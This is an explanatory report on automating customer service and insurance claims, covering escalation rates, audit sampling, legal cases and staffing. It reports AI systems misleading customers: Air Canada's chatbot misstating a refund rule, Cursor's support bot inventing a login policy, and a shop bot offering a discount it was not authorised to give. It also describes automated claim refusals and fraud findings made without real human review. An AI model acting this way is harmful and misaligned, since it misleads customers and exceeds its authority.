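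- **The chatbot itself.** Saying that the first stage was a chatbot reduced its use further only when the waits were longer, averaging 80 seconds instead of 40.

Participants showed little dislike of chatbots themselves. In a preliminary test, they chose between two options that differed only in whether a person or a chatbot came first. Both options had the same two-stage process and the same 50% chance of failure, and 49 of the 100 participants chose the one that started with a person.

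The waits were short and the participants had no real problem to solve, so the experiments can't show how someone with a missing refund would behave. But the results help explain why some customers demand a person before they've said what is wrong. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of the study, concludes that a company adding a chatbot should also rethink its staffing and queues.

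Showing participants the average total time for each channel increased their use of the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, but made little difference when waits were short. Participants were more willing to use a chatbot that told them when it had no solution than one that always suggested something when waits were short, but there was no clear effect when waits were long.

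Participants also chose the chatbot more often when the wait after a failure was shorter. Kagan and colleagues used these choices to estimate the effect of having customers whom the chatbot had failed wait 10% less than those who went straight to a person. Enough customers would then try the chatbot first to cut staffing costs by as much as 11.5–14.7%, depending on how often it succeeded. These estimates come from a model, in which the savings nearly disappear when lines are very short or very long. A cautious company could start by letting customers hold a place in line while they try the chatbot, as Oshrat and colleagues did.

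## Finding the failures among cases that were never escalated

An employee who takes over a chat can see what the software got wrong and correct it. Nobody does this for cases that are never escalated, where a wrong answer leaves much the same record as a right one. The escalation rate alone therefore can't show whether a system is improving.

Suppose a shop's system starts 100,000 cases a month, and its escalation rate falls from 10% to 5%. The system now finishes 5,000 cases a month that would previously have gone to staff. It may have learned to handle them, or 1,000 of those customers may have needed a person and no longer get one. The escalation rate is 5% either way, so the shop has to read conversations to find out which happened, as Salesforce must with its 1% rate.

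### How two wrong answers came to light

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes one such failure. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel.

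Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two tickets for about $800 each, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Staff would not pay, and after weeks of emails he sent them a screenshot of the chat. Three days later, on 8 February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". That was almost three months after the chat. Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the first day to ask about the discount, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards.

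Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. If the chatbot was scripted, it may have given the same answer to everyone who asked.

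The error at Cursor, an AI coding tool, surfaced much faster. In April 2025, users found that switching devices logged them out. Those who asked why received an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that there was no new policy and that Sam was a bot. A user described the problem on the public forums Reddit and Hacker News, and some customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cursor issued a correction about three hours after the Reddit post, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua.

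Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a report that the logouts came from a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two operations finishes first. Users who wrote to support were therefore reporting a real fault, but the bot attributed it to a policy that didn't exist. An employee who didn't recognise the policy might have asked the engineers.

Customers exposed both errors. Moffatt had a screenshot and a refused claim, and Cursor's users could compare their experiences in public. Someone who receives a plausible wrong answer about a $15 fee has neither that kind of evidence nor other customers to compare with, and will probably pay the fee.

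Sometimes another computer system exposes the error. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on agency law, describes a shop's chatbot that offered a discount code it had no authority to give. The code failed when the customer tried to use it, so they paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

Well-documented cases remain scarce. Air Canada was still the lead example in *Courts to Companies*, the trade site PYMNTS's July 2026 review of companies' liability for chatbot answers. Serious errors may be rare, or few customers may be able to prove them.

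### Signals that depend on the customer

The simplest check is to ask customers whether the software solved their problem, but a survey at the end of a chat records what the customer believes at that moment. Moffatt would probably have said yes, because the software's answer was clear and he had no reason to doubt it.

Satisfaction surveys record only the views of those who reply. The Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, reported that 77% of callers were satisfied with its phone service. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) found that this figure came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls, which left out everyone who had failed to reach an employee. In the 2024–25 fiscal year, the phone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering callers the option of speaking to a person, so the surveys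 missed many of the callers with the most reason to be unhappy.

Complaints about the service rose by 145% between 2021–22 and 2024–25. They pointed to problems that the satisfaction figure didn't show, but the number of complaints can't give a failure rate, because customers who haven't noticed a mistake don't complain. A taxpayer who acts on bad advice may not find out until the agency reassesses the return.

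Repeat contacts can be counted without a survey, but they have several causes. The Canada Revenue Agency receives 25–32 million calls a year from about 16–17 million different callers, according to its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing. The agency attributes the repeated calls to demand that exceeds its capacity, and many of those callers had received no answer, right or wrong.

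Counting repeat contacts also misses some failures. Moffatt came back within six days, but through a refund form, so a count of returning chat users would overlook him. A seven-day window would also miss a customer who used most of the 90 days. At Taobao, customers whose chats never went to a person gave lower ratings but came back no more often than others, so a company would reach different conclusions from ratings than from repeat contacts.

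Companies can also have a second model score every conversation for sentiment and send the negative ones to staff. Salesforce adopted this method when it had too many conversations to read by hand. The method finds useful examples, but Potteiger's test suggests that it misses most dissatisfied customers. It would almost certainly have missed Moffatt's chat, because nothing had yet gone wrong from his point of view. It also can't produce a failure rate, because nobody reads the conversations it doesn't flag.

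### Auditing a random sample

A random audit can find failures that customers never noticed. The company takes a random sample of the cases that were never escalated, and a reviewer decides whether each outcome was right and whether a person should have handled the case. The reviewer needs the company's records and policies as well as the transcript. In Moffatt's chat, for example, the chatbot's answer seems fine until the reviewer opens the linked page, which contradicts it.

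Organizations can estimate how often an automated system answers correctly by checking a random sample, though they sometimes assume that they would have to read everything. Charlie, a chatbot that the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) launched in 2020, had answered about 18 million questions by late 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The agency said it could not determine how many answers were correct without reviewing all the transcripts, as reported in Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). That is true only of an exact count. Checking 385 randomly chosen answers would give the share of correct ones to within about five percentage points, at 95% confidence, even with 18 million answers in total.

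Rare failures are harder to measure. Suppose the shop audits 300 of its 95,000 kept cases and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 good cases in a row is

(1 − p)^300

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 300 cases is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A clean audit therefore lets the shop rule out failure rates above 1% by the usual 95% standard, but there could still be as many as 950 failures among the 95,000 cases.

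A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same limit. If an audit of n cases finds no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n.

| Cases audited, no failures found | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that could remain in 95,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 285 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. If the audit of 300 finds three failures, the best estimate is 1%, but the plausible range is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 200 to 2,700 cases.

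A small sample can still reveal a very bad system. The Auditor General's staff asked Charlie six tax questions, and it answered two correctly. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time would do that badly in about 7% of such tests, so the result is a warning but not proof. The auditors also phoned Canada Revenue Agency employees and found that only 17% of their answers to general questions about individual taxes were accurate. The agency replied in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) that this figure came from 50 calls and didn't describe all its calls. The agency is right, but even 50 calls make an accuracy above about 30% implausible for the kind of question the auditors asked.

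But test questions only measure performance on what the tester thought to ask, while a random sample of real cases also includes questions nobody foresaw. When the auditors listened to recordings of real calls, they found that employees had answered 50% of the general individual-tax enquiries accurately, though that figure probably rests on only about ten calls.

The CRA has since expanded a newer chatbot built on generative AI, which answered more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026 (Canada Revenue Agency, *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA*, 2026). iPhone in Canada reports that the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before release. If that held in live use, it gave around 66,000 wrong answers. Another federal team, the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), reported both volume and accuracy for its own answer service,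 which was right on 96.7% of 3,222 questions in its third trial. That implies about 106 wrong answers.

### Sampling more heavily where mistakes cost most

A simple random sample gives a $10 refund and a $2,000 refund the same chance of being selected. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 95,000 kept cases involve large sums and the rest involve small ones. Suppose also that the system gets 1% of each group wrong, and that a mistake costs $2,000 in the large cases and $20 in the small ones.

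| | Large cases | Small cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the system | 1,000 | 94,000 |
| Failures | 10 | 940 |
| Total cost of failures | $20,000 | $18,800 |
| Expected number in a random sample of 300 | 3 | 297 |

The ten large failures cost more than the 940 small ones combined, but a random sample of 300 cases has only about a 3% chance of including any of the large ones. If the shop instead draws 150 large cases and 150 small ones, the chance of including at least one large failure rises to about 80%. The shop would learn less about the small cases, because finding no failures among 150 of them would rule out only failure rates above 2%.

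The shop then has to calculate the rate for each group before combining them. Suppose the audit finds two failures among the 150 large cases and one among the 150 small ones. Scaled to the full size of each group, that is about 13 failures among the large cases and about 627 among the small ones, or 640 in 95,000, a rate of 0.7%. Simply pooling the two samples would give three in 300, overstating the rate at 1%.

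The CRA's figures show how an average can hide a weak group. Its own reviewers found 94% accuracy in 2024–25, but about 80% of its calls were about a specific taxpayer's account. In the Auditor General's sample of recordings, employees answered account questions about individual taxes accurately 93% of the time, compared with 50% for general questions. A company that reports only one overall figure could miss such a gap for years.

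The same approach helps after a change of settings. In the shop whose escalation rate fell from 10% to 5%, the cases to worry about are the 5,000 that the software now keeps but would previously have sent to staff. A random sample of 300 from all 95,000 kept cases would include about 16 of these, and about three of the 1,000 customers who needed a person. A sample of 300 from only the 5,000 would include about 60 of those customers. To identify the 5,000, the shop has to keep running the old escalation rule in the background.

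The amount of money in a case doesn't always reflect how much is at stake. Moffatt's chat involved no payment, so a sample weighted by refund size would have left it out. Sampling by topic, with extra weight on questions about refund rules, deadlines and eligibility, would have had a better chance of catching it. Cursor's false policy mattered because it reached many users at once. A monthly audit would have found it weeks too late, but a sudden jump in messages about logouts might have alerted staff the same day.

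### When the reviewers miss the error

A larger audit doesn't help if the reviewers are too lenient. The CRA evaluated more than 130,000 calls in 2024–25, far more than any table above would require. When the Auditor General's staff checked a sample of those evaluations, they often disagreed with the CRA's reviewers about whether the answers were complete.

| Type of call | Accurate and complete, according to the CRA | Accurate, according to the auditors | Complete, according to the auditors |
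|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

In one case, an evaluator marked a call as accurate after assessing only one of the employee's answers, and the others were wrong. A company can look for such errors by having a second person review some of the same cases without seeing the first verdict. Automated reviewers need the same check, because a model that uses the same outdated help page as the chatbot will probably approve its mistakes. The CRA planned to automate part of its quality assessment in autumn 2025.

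The agency spent over 130,000 hours on these evaluations, about an hour per call, but only 2,200 hours on the resulting coaching, feedback and training. The auditors also found that after one evaluator identified an inaccurate answer, nobody corrected it with the caller. When an audit finds a wrong answer, the customer may still be acting on it, and other customers have often received the same one. Air Canada's representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Searching the chat logs for the same sentence could also have found other travellers who had relied on it.

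## Escalation in insurance and benefit claims

Like a shop handling refunds, an insurer can pay money it doesn't owe or refuse money it does. But while a shopper usually knows what she is owed, a claimant often can't judge whether a letter about policy terms or "medical necessity" is right, and may be ill or out of work when it arrives. For claimants, the overall escalation rate therefore matters less than whether a person looks at a claim before the insurer refuses it.

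### Sorting a claim

Suppose a policyholder reports the theft of a $600 bicycle. What happens next depends on which check, if any, the claim fails.

| Check | Question | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Has the claimant given a date, a description and proof of purchase? | The system asks for what is missing |
| Coverage | Was the policy in force, and does it cover this theft? | Refusal or referral |
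| Fraud score | How closely does the claim resemble past fraud? | Referral to an investigator |
| Value limit | Is the amount small enough for the software to pay alone? | Referral to an adjuster |

A claim that passes all four checks gets straight-through processing. A claim that fails the completeness check may never get a decision. If the cyclist can't find the receipt and gives up, the insurer keeps its money without refusing the claim, much as a caller who hangs up on a phone menu counts as "contained".

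The value limit caps the loss from each wrong payment. If an insurer automatically pays 1,000 claims of $250 and 2% of them are invalid, it loses $5,000. Paying adjusters $20 per claim to check them all would cost $20,000, so by the cost formula the insurer should let the software pay. The limit does not protect a claimant whose valid $250 claim the software refuses.

### Wrong payments and wrong refusals

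As with refunds, a wrong refusal costs the company little unless the customer contests it, and an insurer may expect few customers to do so. The health insurer Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal one type of refusal, according to an internal document described in 2023 by ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation.

Take a valid claim for $200, and suppose that 5% of claimants appeal, every appeal succeeds, and each costs the insurer $300 to handle.

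| | Average cost to the insurer | Average loss to the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the claim | $200 | $0 |
| Refuse the claim | $25 | $190 |

Refusing a valid claim costs the insurer an average of $25, because 5% of claimants appeal and each appeal costs $500, including the claim itself. On these numbers, refusing valid claims saves money if fewer than 40% of claimants appeal. The example leaves out fines, lawsuits and lost customers, which may be large costs but arrive later and are harder to trace to a single refusal.

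Some insurers let software approve claims but not reject them. Suncorp, an Australian insurer, planned such a rule for its AI agents, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*. An executive said all claims an agent would reject "may have to go through a mandatory human review".

### Lemonade's automated claims

Lemonade, a US insurer that sells through an app, has published automation figures since before its 2020 stock market listing. Its claims bot, AI Jim, takes the first report of a loss. According to Lemonade's annual report to US regulators (*Form 10-K*), the bot took 96% of these reports without human help as of 31 December 2025, and the company automated roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. If a claim raises concerns or the bot isn't authorised to settle it, the bot assigns it to an employee based on specialty, qualifications, workload and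 schedule.

The automated share was about a third in 2020. Better software probably explains part of the rise, but Lemonade's business also changed. Pet insurance has become its largest line, and pet owners claim often. If pet claims are simpler than burglary claims, the automated share would have risen even with the same software. The 55% is a share of claims rather than money, so a $60 vet bill counts the same as a claim for a kitchen fire.

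Lemonade spent $44 to handle a pet claim in 2021 and $14 in 2025, according to its *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025*. The company credits AI for the drop. The letter doesn't report how often automated claims are wrongly paid or wrongly denied.

Lemonade's statements about refusals are harder to reconcile. A tweet suggesting that its AI read "non-verbal" signs of fraud in customers' videos caused an outcry, and in May 2021 Lemonade (2021) responded, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." It said that it used facial recognition to find people who claimed under several identities, and that human investigators reviewed those cases. But its 2020 listing documents, as quoted by CNN Business, described the bot as "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention" in about a third of cases.

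A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company understood the "apparent contradiction" and that it used "AI" and "automation" loosely in such documents. Its finance chief, Tim Bixby, told Claims Journal (2021) that a claim could be refused for reasons unrelated to the claimant's face, such as a policy that hadn't taken effect yet or a loss smaller than the deductible.

So Lemonade's promise may mean only that no statistical model refuses claims, while fixed rules still can. The distinction is reasonable, because a rule about dates gives the same answer every time and anyone can check it. But read this way, the promise is narrower than most readers would assume. If a customer enters the wrong date for a leak, a fixed rule can still refuse a valid claim, whereas an employee might have asked about the date.

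### Allianz's Project Nemo

Allianz, a German insurer, chose a much narrower task. Its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, launched in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars. When storms cut the power in Australia, thousands of people claim for spoiled food while adjusters are busy with damaged houses.

Nemo has seven AI agents:

- a planner, which starts and directs the work
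- a cyber agent, which oversees data security
- a coverage agent, which checks the policy
- a weather agent, which looks for a storm that matches the claim
- a fraud agent
- a payout agent, which works out the amount
- an audit agent, which reviews the process and writes a summary of the other agents' decisions

An employee then reads the summary and decides whether to pay. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," an Allianz executive says in the article. So by the definition used here, every claim escalates and Nemo's straight-through rate is zero.

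Allianz says the agents need less than five minutes, and that claims which once took several days now take a day or even a few hours. Most of the remaining wait must then come after the agents finish, while the claim is in the employee's queue or the payment is being made. If Allianz let Nemo pay claims itself and referred only the doubtful ones, it could probably remove much of that wait at little risk, since no single mistake could cost more than 500 dollars. Having a person handle refusals would preserve the protection claimants need most.

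Allianz reports that the system has already cut processing and settlement time by 80%. Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious when it announced an industry award in April 2026, writing that it had piloted the system in Australia and that the system had the "potential" to reduce processing time. Neither account includes the number of claims handled.

The value of the human decision depends on whether the employee checks the summary, which another agent wrote, against the original file. An employee with hundreds of claims waiting after a storm has little reason to do so. Allianz could show how much its staff add by publishing how often they disagree with Nemo.

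### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system is the best-known case in which human review may have been only nominal. Cigna's staff listed the tests and procedures it would accept for each diagnosis, and software flagged claims that didn't match. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Internal records obtained by the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

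Doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 claims. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. A count of escalations would include all 300,000 as cases decided by a person.

Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them than to review and refuse them. An ordinary refusal needed a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives. This expense protected patients by accident until the system cut it to almost nothing, which made refusing small claims profitable. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid,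 saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim.

Muney defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Some of the refused tests were probably unnecessary. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews never denied anyone care because they happened after treatment. Patients could still have to pay, though. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, got a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that confirmed he had a deficiency.

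Cigna also set time targets for reviews outside PxDx. Dashboards from early 2022 listed targets of four minutes for a request for advance approval of treatment and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' group. Some doctors complained that they couldn't do the work properly in four minutes, which is still 200 times as long as the average PxDx review.

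### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this condition because doctors used it. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that the plans could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

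At that stage a US court must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the judge did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to review claims. Cigna (2025) denies wrongdoing and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In its request to dismiss the case, the company called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

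Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that covered their treatments. Three of the six also lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that patients refused through PxDx receive a separate letter and that Cigna hadn't sent one to these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients seldom see how an insurer reached its decision, and one of the other plaintiffs learned that Cigna was using PxDx only by reading ProPublica's article.

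By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs proposed to ask the court by 29 October for permission to represent other patients, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

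### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict concerns how freely employees could disagree with a prediction. The tool, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care, such as a nursing home stay, after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used the tool to override doctors and cut off care under Medicare Advantage, the private version of US public insurance for older people. That month the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's projections.

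UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. It described nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, and said its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Both sides could be partly right. An employee may formally make every decision but have little freedom if a manager measures how far those decisions depart from the prediction.

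The court threw out several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth broke the terms of its coverage documents, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026 a magistrate judge fully or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for company documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

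UnitedHealth later asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). As of that hearing, the court had not decided whether the tool had caused wrongful refusals.

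### Michigan removes the referral

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and used software to accuse people of fraud without any human decision. The system, MiDAS, went into use in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and treated differences as possible fraud. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had earned money before losing a job appeared to have earned it while drawing benefits.

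MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within about ten days, the system could record fraud on its own and demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Unlike a refused insurance claim, a fraud finding left people owing money even if they did nothing.

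The agency ended fully automated fraud decisions in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Among the first 22,427 automated decisions it checked, 93% were wrong. The fuller review gave these results:

| Who made the fraud decision | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% and 85% figures are shares of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims. The software's accusations had a precision of about 15%. A flag with that precision could still have been a useful reason for an employee to phone the claimant, but MiDAS did damage because it used the flag as the decision.

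The 44% is also alarming, because even if the employees prevented thousands of false accusations, they approved about 10,000 others. They worked with the same flags and the same flawed comparison of earnings, and they too may have taken a missing reply as a sign of guilt. The gap between the two groups doesn't measure how much the employees helped, since the groups may have contained different kinds of cases. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

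### Why appeals are poor evidence of the error rate

Michigan could measure its error rate because the agency reviewed the decisions, whether or not anyone had appealed. For most insurers, the public has only appeal figures, which people often misread. In September 2026, people posted on social media that UnitedHealth was using an AI with a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, pointed out that the story dated from 2023. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, so it isn't direct evidence about refusals that nobody appealed.

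Nearly all refusals can go unappealed. US health insurers in one federal dataset issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. Suppose customers appealed 0.2% of one insurer's refusals and won 90% of those appeals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, only 0.18% of the insurer's refusals would be known to be wrong and 0.02% known to be right. The other 99.8% would be untested, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

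The overturn rate can mislead in either direction, depending on who appeals and how the reviewers decide. In this invented example, two insurers each refuse 10,000 claims, and neither reverses a correct refusal.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that were wrong | 10% | 50% |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 5% | 1% |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 0.1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers reverse on appeal | all | one in five |
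| Overturn rate | 85% | 10% |

Insurer A looks far worse by its overturn rate but makes a fifth as many errors. The rate overstates the problem because people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal. New evidence can also inflate it. If a doctor sends a missing scan with the appeal, the insurer may rightly reverse a refusal that was correct given the original file.

Insurer B's rate understates the problem because its reviewers repeat the original mistakes. In Van Terheyden's case, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previous record of vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the blood test. The refusal would have counted as correct in statistics that covered only internal appeals.

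Low appeal rates don't show that claimants agree with the decision. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that insurers know when patients "will grumble but still write a check". To estimate the error rate, an insurer or regulator would have to audit a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

### Laws that reserve refusals for a person

Since before AI became an issue, California's Health and Safety Code has let only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional deny or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that rule. The judge accepted that they had described a violation, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't be overseeing the software.

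SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly applies the principle to AI. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Insurers may still use software to approve requests. The law thus requires human review where a mistake would hurt the patient, but it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require insurers to publish how often reviewers reject the software's advice.

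Later laws in other states are meant to ensure that the reviewer does more than sign off. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's SB 815, as written, is stricter. It bars companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". But if a doctor reads a file because software flagged it and then refuses the claim, lawyers can argue about whether the software partly made the decision.

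These state laws also leave out many patients. Large US employers often pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating those plans as insurance. For these workers, the wording of the plan can matter more than SB 1120, as it did in the Cigna ruling.

The federal government is testing AI-assisted reviews in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval before treatment. The test, called the WISeR model, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. Private companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician can recommend against payment, and doctors can resubmit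 a failed request as often as necessary.

The companies, however, earn a share of the spending they avert. Medicare adjusts their pay based on their performance, which may restrain them, but they still gain from refusals, unlike an employee on a fixed salary. Judging WISeR would require knowing how long its clinicians spend on each proposed refusal and how many of those proposals they reject. ProPublica could report the time spent per refusal at Cigna only because someone shared the company's internal records.

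## The work left for staff once easy cases are automated

How carefully staff can look at a case depends partly on how many other cases are waiting, and therefore on how many staff the company has kept. Companies that automate usually expect to need fewer people, but they can easily overestimate the reduction because software tends to take the short cases first.

### Fewer contacts, but longer ones

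Suppose a call centre receives 1,000 contacts a day. Of these, 700 are easy and take an employee 4 minutes each, while 300 are hard and take 12. The company then installs software that finishes 600 of the easy ones.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy contacts for staff | 700 | 100 | −86% |
| Hard contacts for staff | 300 | 300 | none |
| All contacts for staff | 1,000 | 400 | −60% |
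| Minutes of work | 6,400 | 4,000 | −37.5% |
| Average minutes per contact | 6.4 | 10 | +56% |

Hard cases have gone from 30% to 75% of the *case mix*, the proportions of easy and hard cases in a person's workload. If each employee can spend 400 minutes a day with customers, the centre needed 16 people before and needs 10 now. A manager who cut staff by 60%, to match the fall in contacts, would keep about six, each with more than 11 hours of work a day.

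Targets for handling time go wrong in the same way. If the company keeps its 6.4-minute target, staff can meet it only by cutting the average hard case from 12 minutes to about 7. A target for contacts per day has the same problem, because an employee who used to finish about 62 a day now finishes 40 without having slowed down. Setting separate targets for easy and hard cases would be fairer, as would comparing employees only with colleagues who receive the same mix.

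An employee of Hana Bank in South Korea describes much the same pattern in The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like*. She used to take about 200 calls a day and now takes 120 to 130, but she says the average call lasts two to three times as long. If calls doubled in length, she would spend about 25% more time on the phone each day. Tripling would nearly double her phone time, so that end of her estimate is probably too high. She says the company sees only that calls per person have fallen and decides it needs fewer people.

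### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) reported 90 job cuts in total, including these 45. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, but The Market Online describes this as an expected reduction.

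Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The bank apologised to the employees, who could stay, move to another job in the bank or still take redundancy.

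The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. A bot can answer 2,000 calls a week while the total grows by more than that, and the number of staff a bank needs depends on the calls the bot doesn't answer.

But even a real drop of 2,000 calls a week would hardly justify 45 job cuts. That is about 44 calls per job, so each call would have to take about 51 minutes to fill a 38-hour week. If calls took 6 minutes and employees spent 30 hours a week on the phone, about seven people could handle 2,000 calls. The bank may have counted on other savings as well.

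In November 2026, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring (*Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, The Queenslander, 2026).

### Salesforce's 4,000

Salesforce made a far larger cut. Benioff said on a podcast in summer 2025 that he had reduced the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). That is a 44% reduction, but Salesforce said the same summer that its AI agent had reduced the number of support cases by 5%. If both figures covered the same staff and period, each remaining employee would have about 70% more cases.

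The cut in support jobs probably doesn't closely match the amount of work the AI took over. TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* quotes a spokesperson saying that case numbers had declined and that Salesforce no longer needed to fill every vacancy for support engineers, so some of the reduction came from people leaving. Salesforce also said it had moved hundreds of employees to other departments, such as sales. Support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025, much less than staff numbers had. Some of the jobs may have gone before then, or the cost of the AI may have offset part of the savings.

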